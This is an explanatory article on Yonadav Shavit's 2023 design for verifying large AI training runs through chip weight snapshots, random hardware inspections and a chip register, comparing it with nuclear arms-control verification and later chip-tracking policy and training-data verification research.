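# "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?": Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying large AI training runs

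## The problem and the nuclear precedent, up to March 2023

Verifying AI training means checking from the outside whether a company or state followed agreed rules when it made an AI model. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, published a design for doing this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The design covers only the largest models and relies on inspecting the chips used to train them. Each chip would occasionally save traces of its work, and inspectors would examine a sample of the chips. Shavit described this as a high-level design that was not ready to build and that isolated a set of open problems. He accepted that if those problems had no solution, the design would have to change or offer weaker guarantees.

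A modern AI model is a neural network, and its weights, often billions of numbers, determine what it does. To set the weights, a computer runs data through the network, measures the error, shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The whole computation is called a training run, and researchers measure its size in FLOPs (arithmetic operations). The largest runs take weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of ML chips, which are specialised data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100. These chips differ from gaming processors mainly in how fast they pass data to one another (900 gigabytes a second for the H100, 64 for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card), which matters because chips that share a model must exchange data constantly.

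Chinchilla is a language model that the AI laboratory DeepMind described in 2022. Training it took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so a single one running at full speed would take a little over 18 years to repeat the run. Shavit uses Chinchilla as one of several sample runs to calculate how many chips inspectors would have to examine, hence the title.

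Harmful and harmless training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so an inspector cannot tell them apart by looking at the equipment. The developer could show what kind of training it did by handing over the code, data and finished weights, but these are what companies and governments most want to keep secret. The inspector therefore has to find out what the chips computed without seeing the code, data or weights.

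Governments that cannot tell harmful uses of chips from harmless ones may restrict both. Shavit cites the American export controls of October 2022, which stopped sales of high-performance chips to China partly because of concerns about weapons and human rights abuses, but also affected harmless uses. He suggests that some such restrictions might become unnecessary if the two governments could agree on permitted uses and verify them. He also considers a race in which rivals would all prefer to test their models more carefully, but none can see whether the others are doing so.

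### Prover, Verifier and the rules between them

Shavit states the problem in terms from cryptography. A Prover trains models and wants to show that it obeys the rules, and a Verifier wants to know whether it does. Shavit assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The Verifier can therefore deter cheating by making it likely enough to be detected, without making it impossible. The assumption does not cover a state willing to cheat openly.

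Shavit considers verification in two settings. Within a country, the Verifier is a regulator, backed by civil and criminal penalties, that can make companies keep records, as banks do for transactions. Between countries, the Verifier is a rival state or an international body, and the Prover may be a government with its own hackers and some influence over its chipmakers. Shavit wants the smallest set of actions that would let the Verifier detect a violation with high probability in either setting, at tolerable cost and without leaking the Prover's secrets.

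Shavit leaves the choice of rules open. A Verifier could limit the FLOPs in a run, the training data (for example, by excluding code for exploiting security holes), the training method, or the model's score on an agreed test. It could also combine these limits, so that a model with more than a certain amount of training in writing code must stay below a certain score. Rather than impose a ban, a government might only require a report of each large run, require approval beforehand, or insist on safety modifications to the finished model. Setting the thresholds is a separate problem, and Shavit concedes that nobody could yet reliably predict which capabilities a given amount of computation would produce.

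The scheme does not cover small training runs, though Shavit grants that small models can do serious harm. It also excludes personal computers, because policing them would require surveillance of private citizens that he considers unacceptable. It does not stop anyone who has a forbidden model's weights from copying them undetectably and running them on consumer hardware. Hundreds of thousands of ML chips were also already in use by 2023, many without the security features that the design needs. Together with consumer hardware, these chips limit how small a training run a Verifier could hope to catch. The scheme is therefore useful only to the extent that the most dangerous models need large training runs, which Shavit takes as a premise.

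### What nuclear inspectors already do

Shavit's main precedent is uranium enrichment. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs; for a bomb, the operator runs the machines longer and in a different configuration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they use their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Shavit partly credits this system for the fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons while 33 have nuclear power.

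Shavit's example of a bargain between rivals is START, the series of treaties limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia let American inspectors make random checks on its missiles because in exchange it could be certain that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

Shavit spends only a few sentences on this history. Mauricio Baker of Stanford examined it in a companion study the following month, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which supplies most of the evidence on whether the precedents hold. For example, Shavit borrows from financial audits the principle that a Prover who refuses to cooperate gives grounds for presuming guilt, but the IAEA has this principle too. The agency can report a state to the UN Security Council because it cannot verify compliance, even without proof of diversion. In practice, Baker adds,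 the agency seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of serious violations.

Shavit also likes that the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret. A Prover would have to commit to its account of a training run without knowing which tests the Verifier will apply, and that uncertainty might deter cheating even if each test is imperfect. Baker's account suggests that much of the undisclosed work happens outside the IAEA, which learns of suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence services. Those services decide what to share and when.

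Another lesson is that very strict verification can backfire by making states less likely to comply, so Shavit wants to keep the burden on the Prover low. He also describes his framework as non-coercive, because the Prover must continue to take part voluntarily, as states do in arms control. States can withdraw from such agreements. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons several years later.

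### Baker's reading of the record

Baker sorts nuclear agreements into three types. Under nonproliferation treaties such as the NPT, states declare their nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the declarations by counting, weighing, sampling and filming. Under the American-Russian treaties with the strongest checks, each side lists where its missiles and bombers are, and the other checks the list with satellites and a yearly quota of visits. Test bans rely on distant sensors, including an international network of about 300 stations, to detect the waves and airborne particles from an explosion.

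Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each type. The sensor network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Inspectors working under the IAEA's stronger rules found unexplained uranium particles at three suspect sites in Iran.

This record is limited evidence, as Baker partly acknowledges. Few observers think that Washington or Moscow ever tried to keep far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught such an attempt. Only Iran appears to have pursued a weapons programme under the stronger IAEA rules. Any programme that stayed secret would be missing from this count, although Baker expects few of those, since a state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know.

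Under the weaker IAEA rules, inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The worst failure was in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb with a programme housed in buildings next to the declared ones. The outside world discovered the programme only after the American-led coalition won the Gulf War in 1991. Governments responded with the Additional Protocols, agreements under which a state declares more and inspectors can ask to visit nearly any location. Each state has to ratify its own protocol, and by 2023 many had not.

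The negotiators of the original rules had assumed that intelligence services would find and report any secret plant. An unregistered stock of ML chips would be the AI equivalent of Iraq's hidden buildings, so Shavit's design includes tracking chips from the factory.

Baker expresses "qualified optimism" that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI training through its hardware would be no greater than those some nuclear systems had faced, and that states had adopted those systems anyway and they had worked. On secrecy, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and under New START, a 2010 treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. On cost, he roughly calculates that AI inspections would cost no more than states already accept for nonproliferation; the IAEA's verification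 budget for 2022 was about $150 million. As for legal and cultural resistance, every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers let inspectors see medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

The preparations are substantial, however. Somebody has to develop secure, affordable ways of checking chips that also protect secrets, and governments have to set up an incomplete system that they can quickly strengthen later. The first task is largely the technical problem that Shavit leaves open. Baker's optimism depends on solving that problem, so it is little reason to think that anyone will.

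### Where the analogy strains

Baker himself lists differences between verifying nuclear activity and verifying AI training. Uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and training has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to establish what a piece of software did. But AI verification has an advantage in that the supply chain for advanced chips involves far fewer parties than the one for uranium.

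Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI risks are harder to measure than nuclear weapons. Inspectors used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Experts on both sides could validate the warhead readings against an objective standard, but no comparable instrument shows in advance that an AI system will do harm. This is a serious objection to rules about how a model behaves. It is a weaker objection to a limit on FLOPs, which is closer to counting missiles.

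Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead AI development, that small laboratories can make progress, and that the technology may advance while diplomats are still negotiating. The IAEA already inspects many privately run nuclear plants, and Shavit deliberately leaves out small laboratories. The objection about speed is harder to answer from the nuclear record.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects more basically that applying the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete for the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it (NIPP, 2026). Uranium enrichment is also dual-use, so general usefulness alone does not rule out inspection. But a state can run power stations without weapons-grade uranium, whereas the largest training runs may also be the most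 commercially valuable.

Inspectors can also learn more than they need to verify compliance. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the transparency that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks in August 2026, builds on the same work. It begins with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each visit to find out was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

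Daley warns that such problems make one another worse in AI. More assurance exposes more secrets, but protecting those secrets leaves doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Better AI analysis helps the Verifier detect cheating, but it also helps the Verifier use the same records to infer things the Prover never meant to reveal.

Baker's study provides part of the answer. States did let inspectors near their most sensitive weapons, with precautions, and widened access step by step. It is less clear that such precautions would work for AI chips. A cover over a warhead works because both sides know roughly what a human eye can see through it, but nobody can say as confidently what a future AI system could extract from a chip's records.

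Daley also objects that the analogy is "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested on an acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, while a state that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the AI race has no such reason to hold back. Daley therefore considers a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without any cap. Even this would require both governments to value warning of the other's runs more than concealment of their own. Baker's study doesn't address whether they would, or Daley's broader objection, because it sets aside every reason for a treaty to fail other than verification.

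The precedent has also weakened since 2023. Baker already cited a 2022 report that Russia had paused inspections under New START. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, according to Rakotoarimanga's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (2026). President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits, and no negotiations on a successor are under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable and no plans for arms-control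 talks.

New START may be less of an exception than Baker's selection of treaties suggests. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight and that independent inspection has been in decline for thirty years.

None of this shows that inspectors missed large-scale cheating. States stopped being willing to accept inspections, and Shavit's scheme depends on the same willingness. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda nevertheless advises doing the technical work before the politics allow a treaty (Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*). The test-ban sensors are a good example of why, since states built a working network even though the comprehensive test ban of 1996 has never entered into force.

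## The March 2023 design: chip logs, inspections and a register of chips

Shavit's technical proposal starts with each chip occasionally saving the model weights in its memory, as evidence of the training it took part in. He calls this saved copy a weight snapshot. A large model has too many weights for one chip's memory, so developers split them across chips, and each snapshot covers only one chip's piece. The chips update their weights after every training step, so a snapshot records the current result of the run as millions or billions of numbers. A different run would almost certainly not produce the same numbers.

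### What a chip records

The chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, takes the snapshots. At every tick of the chip's clock, the firmware has a small chance of briefly freezing the chip and copying the weights to its host computer. The owner keeps this copy in its own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that matches only that data and does not reveal it.

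The hash stays in a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can write to, which suits data centres with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, then waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The Verifier can later use the hash to demand the original weights, and the owner cannot hand over different ones because they would not match. (The owner must also produce a training record that accounts for those weights, which is a much harder thing to check.)

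The chip has to take snapshots at random times, because an owner who knew when the next one was due could load harmless weights just before it and put the real ones back afterwards. Shavit considers having a central server order the snapshots instead, but an owner could make the same swap before passing the order to the chip.

The logging works only if the owner cannot install firmware that leaves it out. The chip must reject any firmware that the chipmaker has not signed, and the chipmaker must sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. If the chipmaker has signed versions without logging in the past, the chip must also block downgrades to them. An owner might install the right version only shortly before an inspection, so the chip may need to send an attestation, a signed statement of which firmware it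 is running, well in advance.

It is less clear how the firmware would find the weights to copy. Training programs store them in different regions of memory, so the chip's owner might have to declare the region, and the Verifier would later check this against the program. People also use ML chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to detect that it is training a neural network. Until somebody finds one, some chips will have to run without the logging firmware. He would also like to exempt chips used for teaching and small-scale research.

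The guarantee then covers only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor. This is a large concession, because a Prover planning a forbidden run would use the exempt chips, and the more of them it had, the larger the run it could hide. Shavit suggests that Verifiers could press Provers to include more of their chips over time. Another option is to restrict the connections between exempt chips so that they cannot train a large model together, but he leaves open how an inspector would later confirm how a data centre had connected them.

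### Why inspectors have to see the chip

Shavit thinks that remote reports, using signed logs and firmware attestation, may be enough to deter most Provers. But a state can keep a chip in its own laboratory for as long as it likes, and hardware-security specialists generally accept that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat both attestation and the check on firmware signatures. Inspections help because most such attacks damage the chip. Shavit expects this damage to be nearly impossible to hide from someone who later examines the chip, especially if chipmakers add packaging that shows signs of opening.

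An inspector first compares the chip's serial number with the one the Verifier asked for, to confirm that the Prover has presented the right chip and has not secretly sold it. The inspector then reads the hashes in the log and finally checks the logging mechanism for signs of tampering. The inspection can take place in the data centre, or the Prover can remove the storage from the server and send the rest to a neutral site, which may suit owners who do not want foreign inspectors in the building.

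Inspection does not help against a chipmaker that colludes with the Prover. A government might persuade its national chip company to sign firmware with a hidden way to switch off the logging, or to build the weakness into the hardware, and an undamaged chip would then produce a false log. Shavit considers such supply-chain attacks a global problem beyond the scope of his paper, but he recommends open designs for the root of trust, the part of a chip that checks firmware and holds its keys, so that a distrustful government can search the design for backdoors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed by 2023 to integrate one such design, called Caliptra. However, an open design does not prove that a factory built the chip to match it, so this part of the scheme is weaker between rival states than for a domestic regulator.

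### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier needs to find only one incriminating chip from each forbidden run. Shavit calculates how many random inspections make that likely.

Let H be the number of FLOPs above which the rules apply to a training run, C the number of chips the Prover owns, and a the number of FLOPs one chip can perform in a day. To do H FLOPs in T days, the Prover needs at least H/(aT) chips. An inspector who picks one of the Prover's chips at random therefore has a probability of at least H/(aTC) of picking one used in the run.

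That chip must also have taken a snapshot. Let f be the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tm the length in days of the monitoring period, after which the inspectors draw a new sample. Because snapshots come at random moments, a chip goes through a whole period without taking any with probability e^(−f × Tm). So the probability that one inspection finds incriminating evidence is

q = (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

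All of s inspections fail with probability (1 − q)^s, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^s. If the Verifier wants to succeed with probability p, it needs

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

inspections. A run that lasts several monitoring periods gives the inspectors several samples, T/Tm of them, so they can multiply s by Tm/T to get the number for each period.

Training Chinchilla takes H = 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs. A Prover with 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs a day, could finish the run in 30 days using 222 of them. Shavit assumes a 30-day monitoring period and one snapshot per chip every ten days on average (f = 0.1), so about 95% of the chips take at least one snapshot in that period. This makes q about 0.0021. For a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run, the Verifier needs about 1,090 inspections a month, or 13,300 a year. Doubling the inspections would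 raise that chance to 99%.

Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H FLOPs. A snapshot from the first H FLOPs doesn't show that a run exceeded H, because the Prover might have stopped there, and the chance of catching a snapshot taken just after that point is tiny. In a run of 2H, every snapshot from the second half counts as evidence. So 13,300 inspections a year would catch a run that used twice as much computing as Chinchilla's. To be as sure of catching a run of Chinchilla's own size, the Verifier would have to set H at half that size and make about 26,500 inspections a year. Shavit thinks missing runs between H and 2H may not matter much, because a model's error falls at best logarithmically as computing grows.

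On the other hand, Shavit assumes that the Prover's chips run at full speed without pause. A real Prover would need more chips than his formula gives, which would make it easier to catch.

Shavit makes the same calculation for several runs. GPT-3 and PaLM are language models from OpenAI and Google, and the last three rows are projections for larger models.

| Training run | H in FLOPs | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
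|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | too large for this stock | 58 |

The number of inspections is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run and proportional to the stock of chips. Shavit's figures for an owner with only 1,000 chips are slightly too high. He gives 132 inspections for Chinchilla, but his formula gives about 118. He apparently replaced ln(1 − q) with −q, which is accurate only for small q, and here q is 0.21. The error is harmless because it leads to a few more inspections than necessary.

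### Could the Prover spread the work differently?

A Prover might try to avoid detection by using a few chips for a long time, so that inspectors are less likely to pick one of them, but a longer run also passes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit shows in an appendix that these effects nearly cancel. If the chance of detection starts at 90%, it falls by less than 5% even when the Prover waits up to a hundred times longer for its model. In the most extreme case he plots, where the original run used a fifth of all the Prover's chips, the chance drops from 90% to about 87%.

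The Prover could instead use many chips briefly, so that most of them never take a snapshot, but Shavit proves that this never lowers the chance of detection. The total chip time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too, and they are spread over more chips. If the Prover in the Chinchilla example used 2,222 chips for three days instead of 222 for thirty, q would rise from 0.0021 to about 0.0058.

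Several Provers could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run, which a government might order its companies to do. An inspector who audited only one of them would have little chance of detecting the run. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single stock and sampling from it. This needs many more inspections and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

Shavit estimates how many inspections would be needed if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is more than five times the number of chips that existed in 2022. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOPs anywhere on earth within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to make roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The figure of 1,000, about four chips per working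 day, is a guess, because nobody had tried such inspections when Shavit wrote. The estimate also leaves out the people and computers needed to check training records.

The result depends on the total capacity of the world's chips (a × C), so replacing old chips with a smaller number of faster ones does not reduce the work. Suppose total capacity equals 20 million H100s. A rule on runs above 10^27 FLOPs would then need about 1,500 inspections a year, which two inspectors could do at Shavit's rate. A rule at 10^25 FLOPs would need about 153,000. If the largest runs keep taking the same share of the world's capacity, a rule that applies only to them will never need more inspections. A fixed threshold will need more every year, and one tied to a fixed level of capability will be even harder to enforce, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with fewer FLOPs.

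Snapshots are more disruptive in very large runs. A run of 10^27 FLOPs in 30 days would occupy about 386,000 H100s at full speed. With one snapshot per chip every ten days, some chip would stop about every two seconds, and Shavit warns that all the others may have to wait for it. The Verifier could compensate for taking a tenth as many snapshots by doing about 5,600 inspections a year instead of 1,500. That looks like a good exchange for frontier runs, where inspections are few anyway, but it would be a poor one at 10^25 FLOPs.

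### The register of chips

These calculations assume that C is known, but inspecting declared chips cannot reveal a training run on undeclared ones. Shavit therefore proposes an international chip-owner directory that records who holds each ML chip and that every Prover and Verifier trusts.

Counting chips would start at the factory. Shavit found fewer than two dozen plants worldwide in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the manufacturing generation needed for efficient ML chips. A consortium of governments could monitor their production lines, with continuous video of the key machines, as Baker suggests. It could detect new plants by tracking sales of the lithography equipment that prints the circuits.

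The plants produce chips on wafers, which other companies then cut up and package. There are many more of these companies than plants, so the consortium would need a secure chain of custody, in which the last firm to hold a wafer or chip is responsible if it goes missing. When a chip reaches its final owner, the consortium enters its identity number in the directory, and the owner reports any later sale or damage. The random inspections also test the directory, since an owner who has sold a chip without reporting the sale cannot produce it. If one owner reports losing many chips, the consortium investigates.

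Shavit considers the chip register a natural extension of the tracking that export controls already require. Data-centre operators buy most ML chips and are well placed to report on them. Governments may be unable to find the chips already in use, let alone refit them, and Shavit can only expect those chips to matter less as newer ones overtake them.

### Chip tracking in 2025 and 2026

Experience with export controls since then suggests that keeping such a register would be harder than Shavit implies. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each were only as fast as an H100, and a single owner could link them all, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOPs in under four weeks. This is an upper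 limit, because the chips presumably went to many buyers, but it gives an idea of how much an incomplete register could miss.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, said that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that runs export controls, had no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments, a practice also described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Chipmakers once had employees follow a production run from the factory and account for every sealed crate, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this as expensive, open to abuse and difficult with millions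 of chips.

A cheaper way is to have the chip answer a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, concludes that chipmakers could soon do this with software alone at fairly low cost, and suggests combining it with a central register of chips.

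The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of tracking compulsory for American chip exports. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as requiring "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export and requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among mechanisms. On-site audits are one of about four options, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, and the text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Shavit's formula also fails if the Prover can predict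 which chips the inspectors will choose.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

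On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years.

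The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval the Act's supporters needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, and that Congress expected to publish the text within days. One of the other bills would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

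Shavit hoped that verification would let governments relax such bans, while Congress wants tracking to enforce one. Beijing had already denounced the three measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The directory needs the trust of both sides, and China is unlikely to trust a register that the American government and an American company keep to enforce a ban.

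A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a better reason to add logs like Shavit's than to reject tracking altogether, as the article does. Neither the Chip Security Act nor Fleet Intelligence requires such logs.

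## Checking a developer's record of its training, 2021 to 2026

The Verifier learns very little from finding a weight snapshot on a sampled chip. The Verifier still doesn't know what the other chips' pieces of the model contain, or even how many pieces there are, and can't tell from the weights alone how long the run lasted, which data went into it or whether it broke a rule.

Snapshots of a model's weights are good evidence of the training run that produced them. Even with every weight rounded to a single bit, one piece of a snapshot has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, and the developer's code, settings and data determine almost exactly which one results. Shavit therefore requires the developer, called the Prover, to keep a training transcript containing the settings M (including the code and the random seed), the data D in the order the model saw them, and a series W of checkpoints,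 or full copies of the weights saved during the run. For each snapshot that inspectors find, the Prover must supply a transcript that leads to it. This includes snapshots from small runs, since a snapshot looks the same whatever the size of the run.

If the transcript is true, the Verifier can use it to count the FLOPs, examine the data and test the finished model, but it is difficult to confirm that the transcript is true. Repeating every run in full would take as much computing as the original training, and the results still wouldn't match exactly, because hardware noise makes repeated runs diverge. Even a close match wouldn't prove the transcript true, since the Prover might have constructed a second transcript that leads to the same weights. In the crudest version of this deception, the Prover claims that the snapshot shows the random initial weights, before any training.

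### Proof-of-Learning

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues addressed a similar problem with Proof-of-Learning, a method that lets a developer show that it trained a model, for example in a dispute over ownership. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, which a thief who copied only the finished weights would not have.

The Verifier checks that the starting weights look random and then chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_(i+k), that lie k training steps apart. Starting from W_i, it repeats those k steps with the recorded data and gets its own result, W′_(i+k). It accepts the segment if the distance between the two results is small:

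‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

The tolerance ε allows for hardware noise and depends on the number of steps. If a run has 1,000 segments and the Verifier repeats ten of them, the check takes about 1% of the compute used in the original training. Later papers showed that a forger could fool the original checks.

### Why Shavit's problem is harder

Shavit needs a stricter guarantee, which he calls Proof-of-Training-Transcript. The Prover must show that the reported transcript is the one that really produced the snapshot, or at least is very close to it. The Verifier's procedure V should nearly always accept a true transcript T for the weights W_t:

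Pr[V(T, W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ₁, for some small δ₁

A fake transcript differs substantially from the true one, either in its data (Shavit counts inserted and deleted data points) or in its settings. A protocol is "J-efficient" if V takes at most J time. It is "F-hard" if no method A that runs in less than F time can turn a true transcript into a fake for which

Pr[V(A(T), W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ₂

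A useful protocol has a small J and an F so large that cheating is impractical. The last formula seems to contain an error, because if δ₂ is small, as δ₁ is, a protocol would count as hard to cheat even if fakes passed almost every time. The bound should presumably be δ₂ itself.

The Prover here has two advantages over the thief in Proof-of-Learning. It ran the training, so it knows the true transcript and can base a fake on it. It may also be willing to spend more than the original run cost. Proof-of-Learning only has to stop forgers who spend less, but a government hiding a forbidden run might pay double.

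The Prover has to match only one piece of the model, but Shavit argues informally that this would not make faking the record much easier. If the Prover changed the layers around that piece, it would have to invent data that still sent the piece exactly the same inputs and corrections at each step. The altered layers would also need their own believable training history.

Shavit had no complete solution in 2023, but he proposed several partial ones. The Verifier could insist that every run start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. This would prevent a Prover from reporting one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. The Prover could also commit to its settings and data before training by having the chip's firmware log a hash of them. Nobody knows yet what the weights will be when the chip takes a snapshot, so the Prover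 can't design a fake run that ends with those weights. The undisclosed tests that Shavit borrows from the IAEA would also deter cheating.

### The trusted cluster

The Verifier has to run these checks without seeing the Prover's code, data or weights. Shavit's answer is a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. A neutral third party could run it, or both sides could oversee it together. The procedure would go as follows:

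1. During training, the Prover saves its settings, data order and checkpoints, and records any randomness so that the cluster can repeat the steps.
2. The Prover gives the Verifier the hashes of its chips' snapshots and of the matching transcripts, but not the transcripts themselves.
3. After inspecting a sample of chips, the Verifier chooses which segments to repeat and which data to examine.
4. The Verifier enters the hashes into the cluster, and the Prover enters the original files. The cluster confirms that they match.
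5. The cluster loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the snapshot, and compares the relevant piece of the result with the snapshot, within a tolerance ε.
6. It reports only whether the Prover passed. A failure leads to an investigation.
7. If the transcript passes, the Verifier uses the cluster to check the rules themselves, for example by running the finished model on an agreed test.

The hashes stop the Prover from changing its record of the training after it learns which segments the Verifier has chosen. The two sides might need a separate cluster for each type of chip, and the Prover has to store every checkpoint until the inspection, each of which may take up terabytes. Shavit expects the total cost to grow in proportion to the Prover's computing, and considers an overhead of 1% much easier to accept than 20%.

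### Testing for memorised data

Shavit and two researchers from Toronto soon tried out part of this. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, July 2023) defines a slightly narrower problem, Proof-of-Training-Data, in which the Prover must show which data produced a model but need not separately prove its settings. The definition requires the Verifier to reject fakes with a probability of at least 1 − δ₂, which avoids the slip in Shavit's formula.

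Their main test relies on a pattern that they believed nobody had documented before. A language model predicts text that it has just trained on a little better than similar text that it has not seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measure it with a memorisation score for a data point d and a checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, and the held-out data are texts that the Prover kept out of training. Suppose the Prover claims that a news article was in the seventh segment of its data. At checkpoint 6, the model's loss on the article is 3.2, the same as its average on held-out articles, so the score is 0. At checkpoint 7, the loss on the article is 2.9 and the held-out average is 3.1, so the score has risen to 0.2. If the Prover had made up checkpoint 7 instead of training on the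 article, the score would not have risen. A single article is weak evidence, so the Verifier averages over a random sample. The Verifier only has to run the model, which takes much less computation than training it.

A variant of the test estimates how much of the claimed data the Prover may have skipped. The Verifier measures how much each held-out text's score changed during a segment and finds the cutoff below which the lowest 10% of changes fall. If the Prover used all the data it claims, far fewer than 10% of the claimed texts should fall below that cutoff. If 6% do, the Prover may have skipped up to 60% of the segment's data (6% divided by 10%). A high figure is a reason to repeat the segment, but it doesn't prove cheating because it is only an upper limit.

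These tests show whether the checkpoints fit the claimed data, but a Prover might find other data that fit them too. It could choose starting weights that already lie close to the ones it wants to reach, or invent or reorder data so that each step pushes the weights towards them. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

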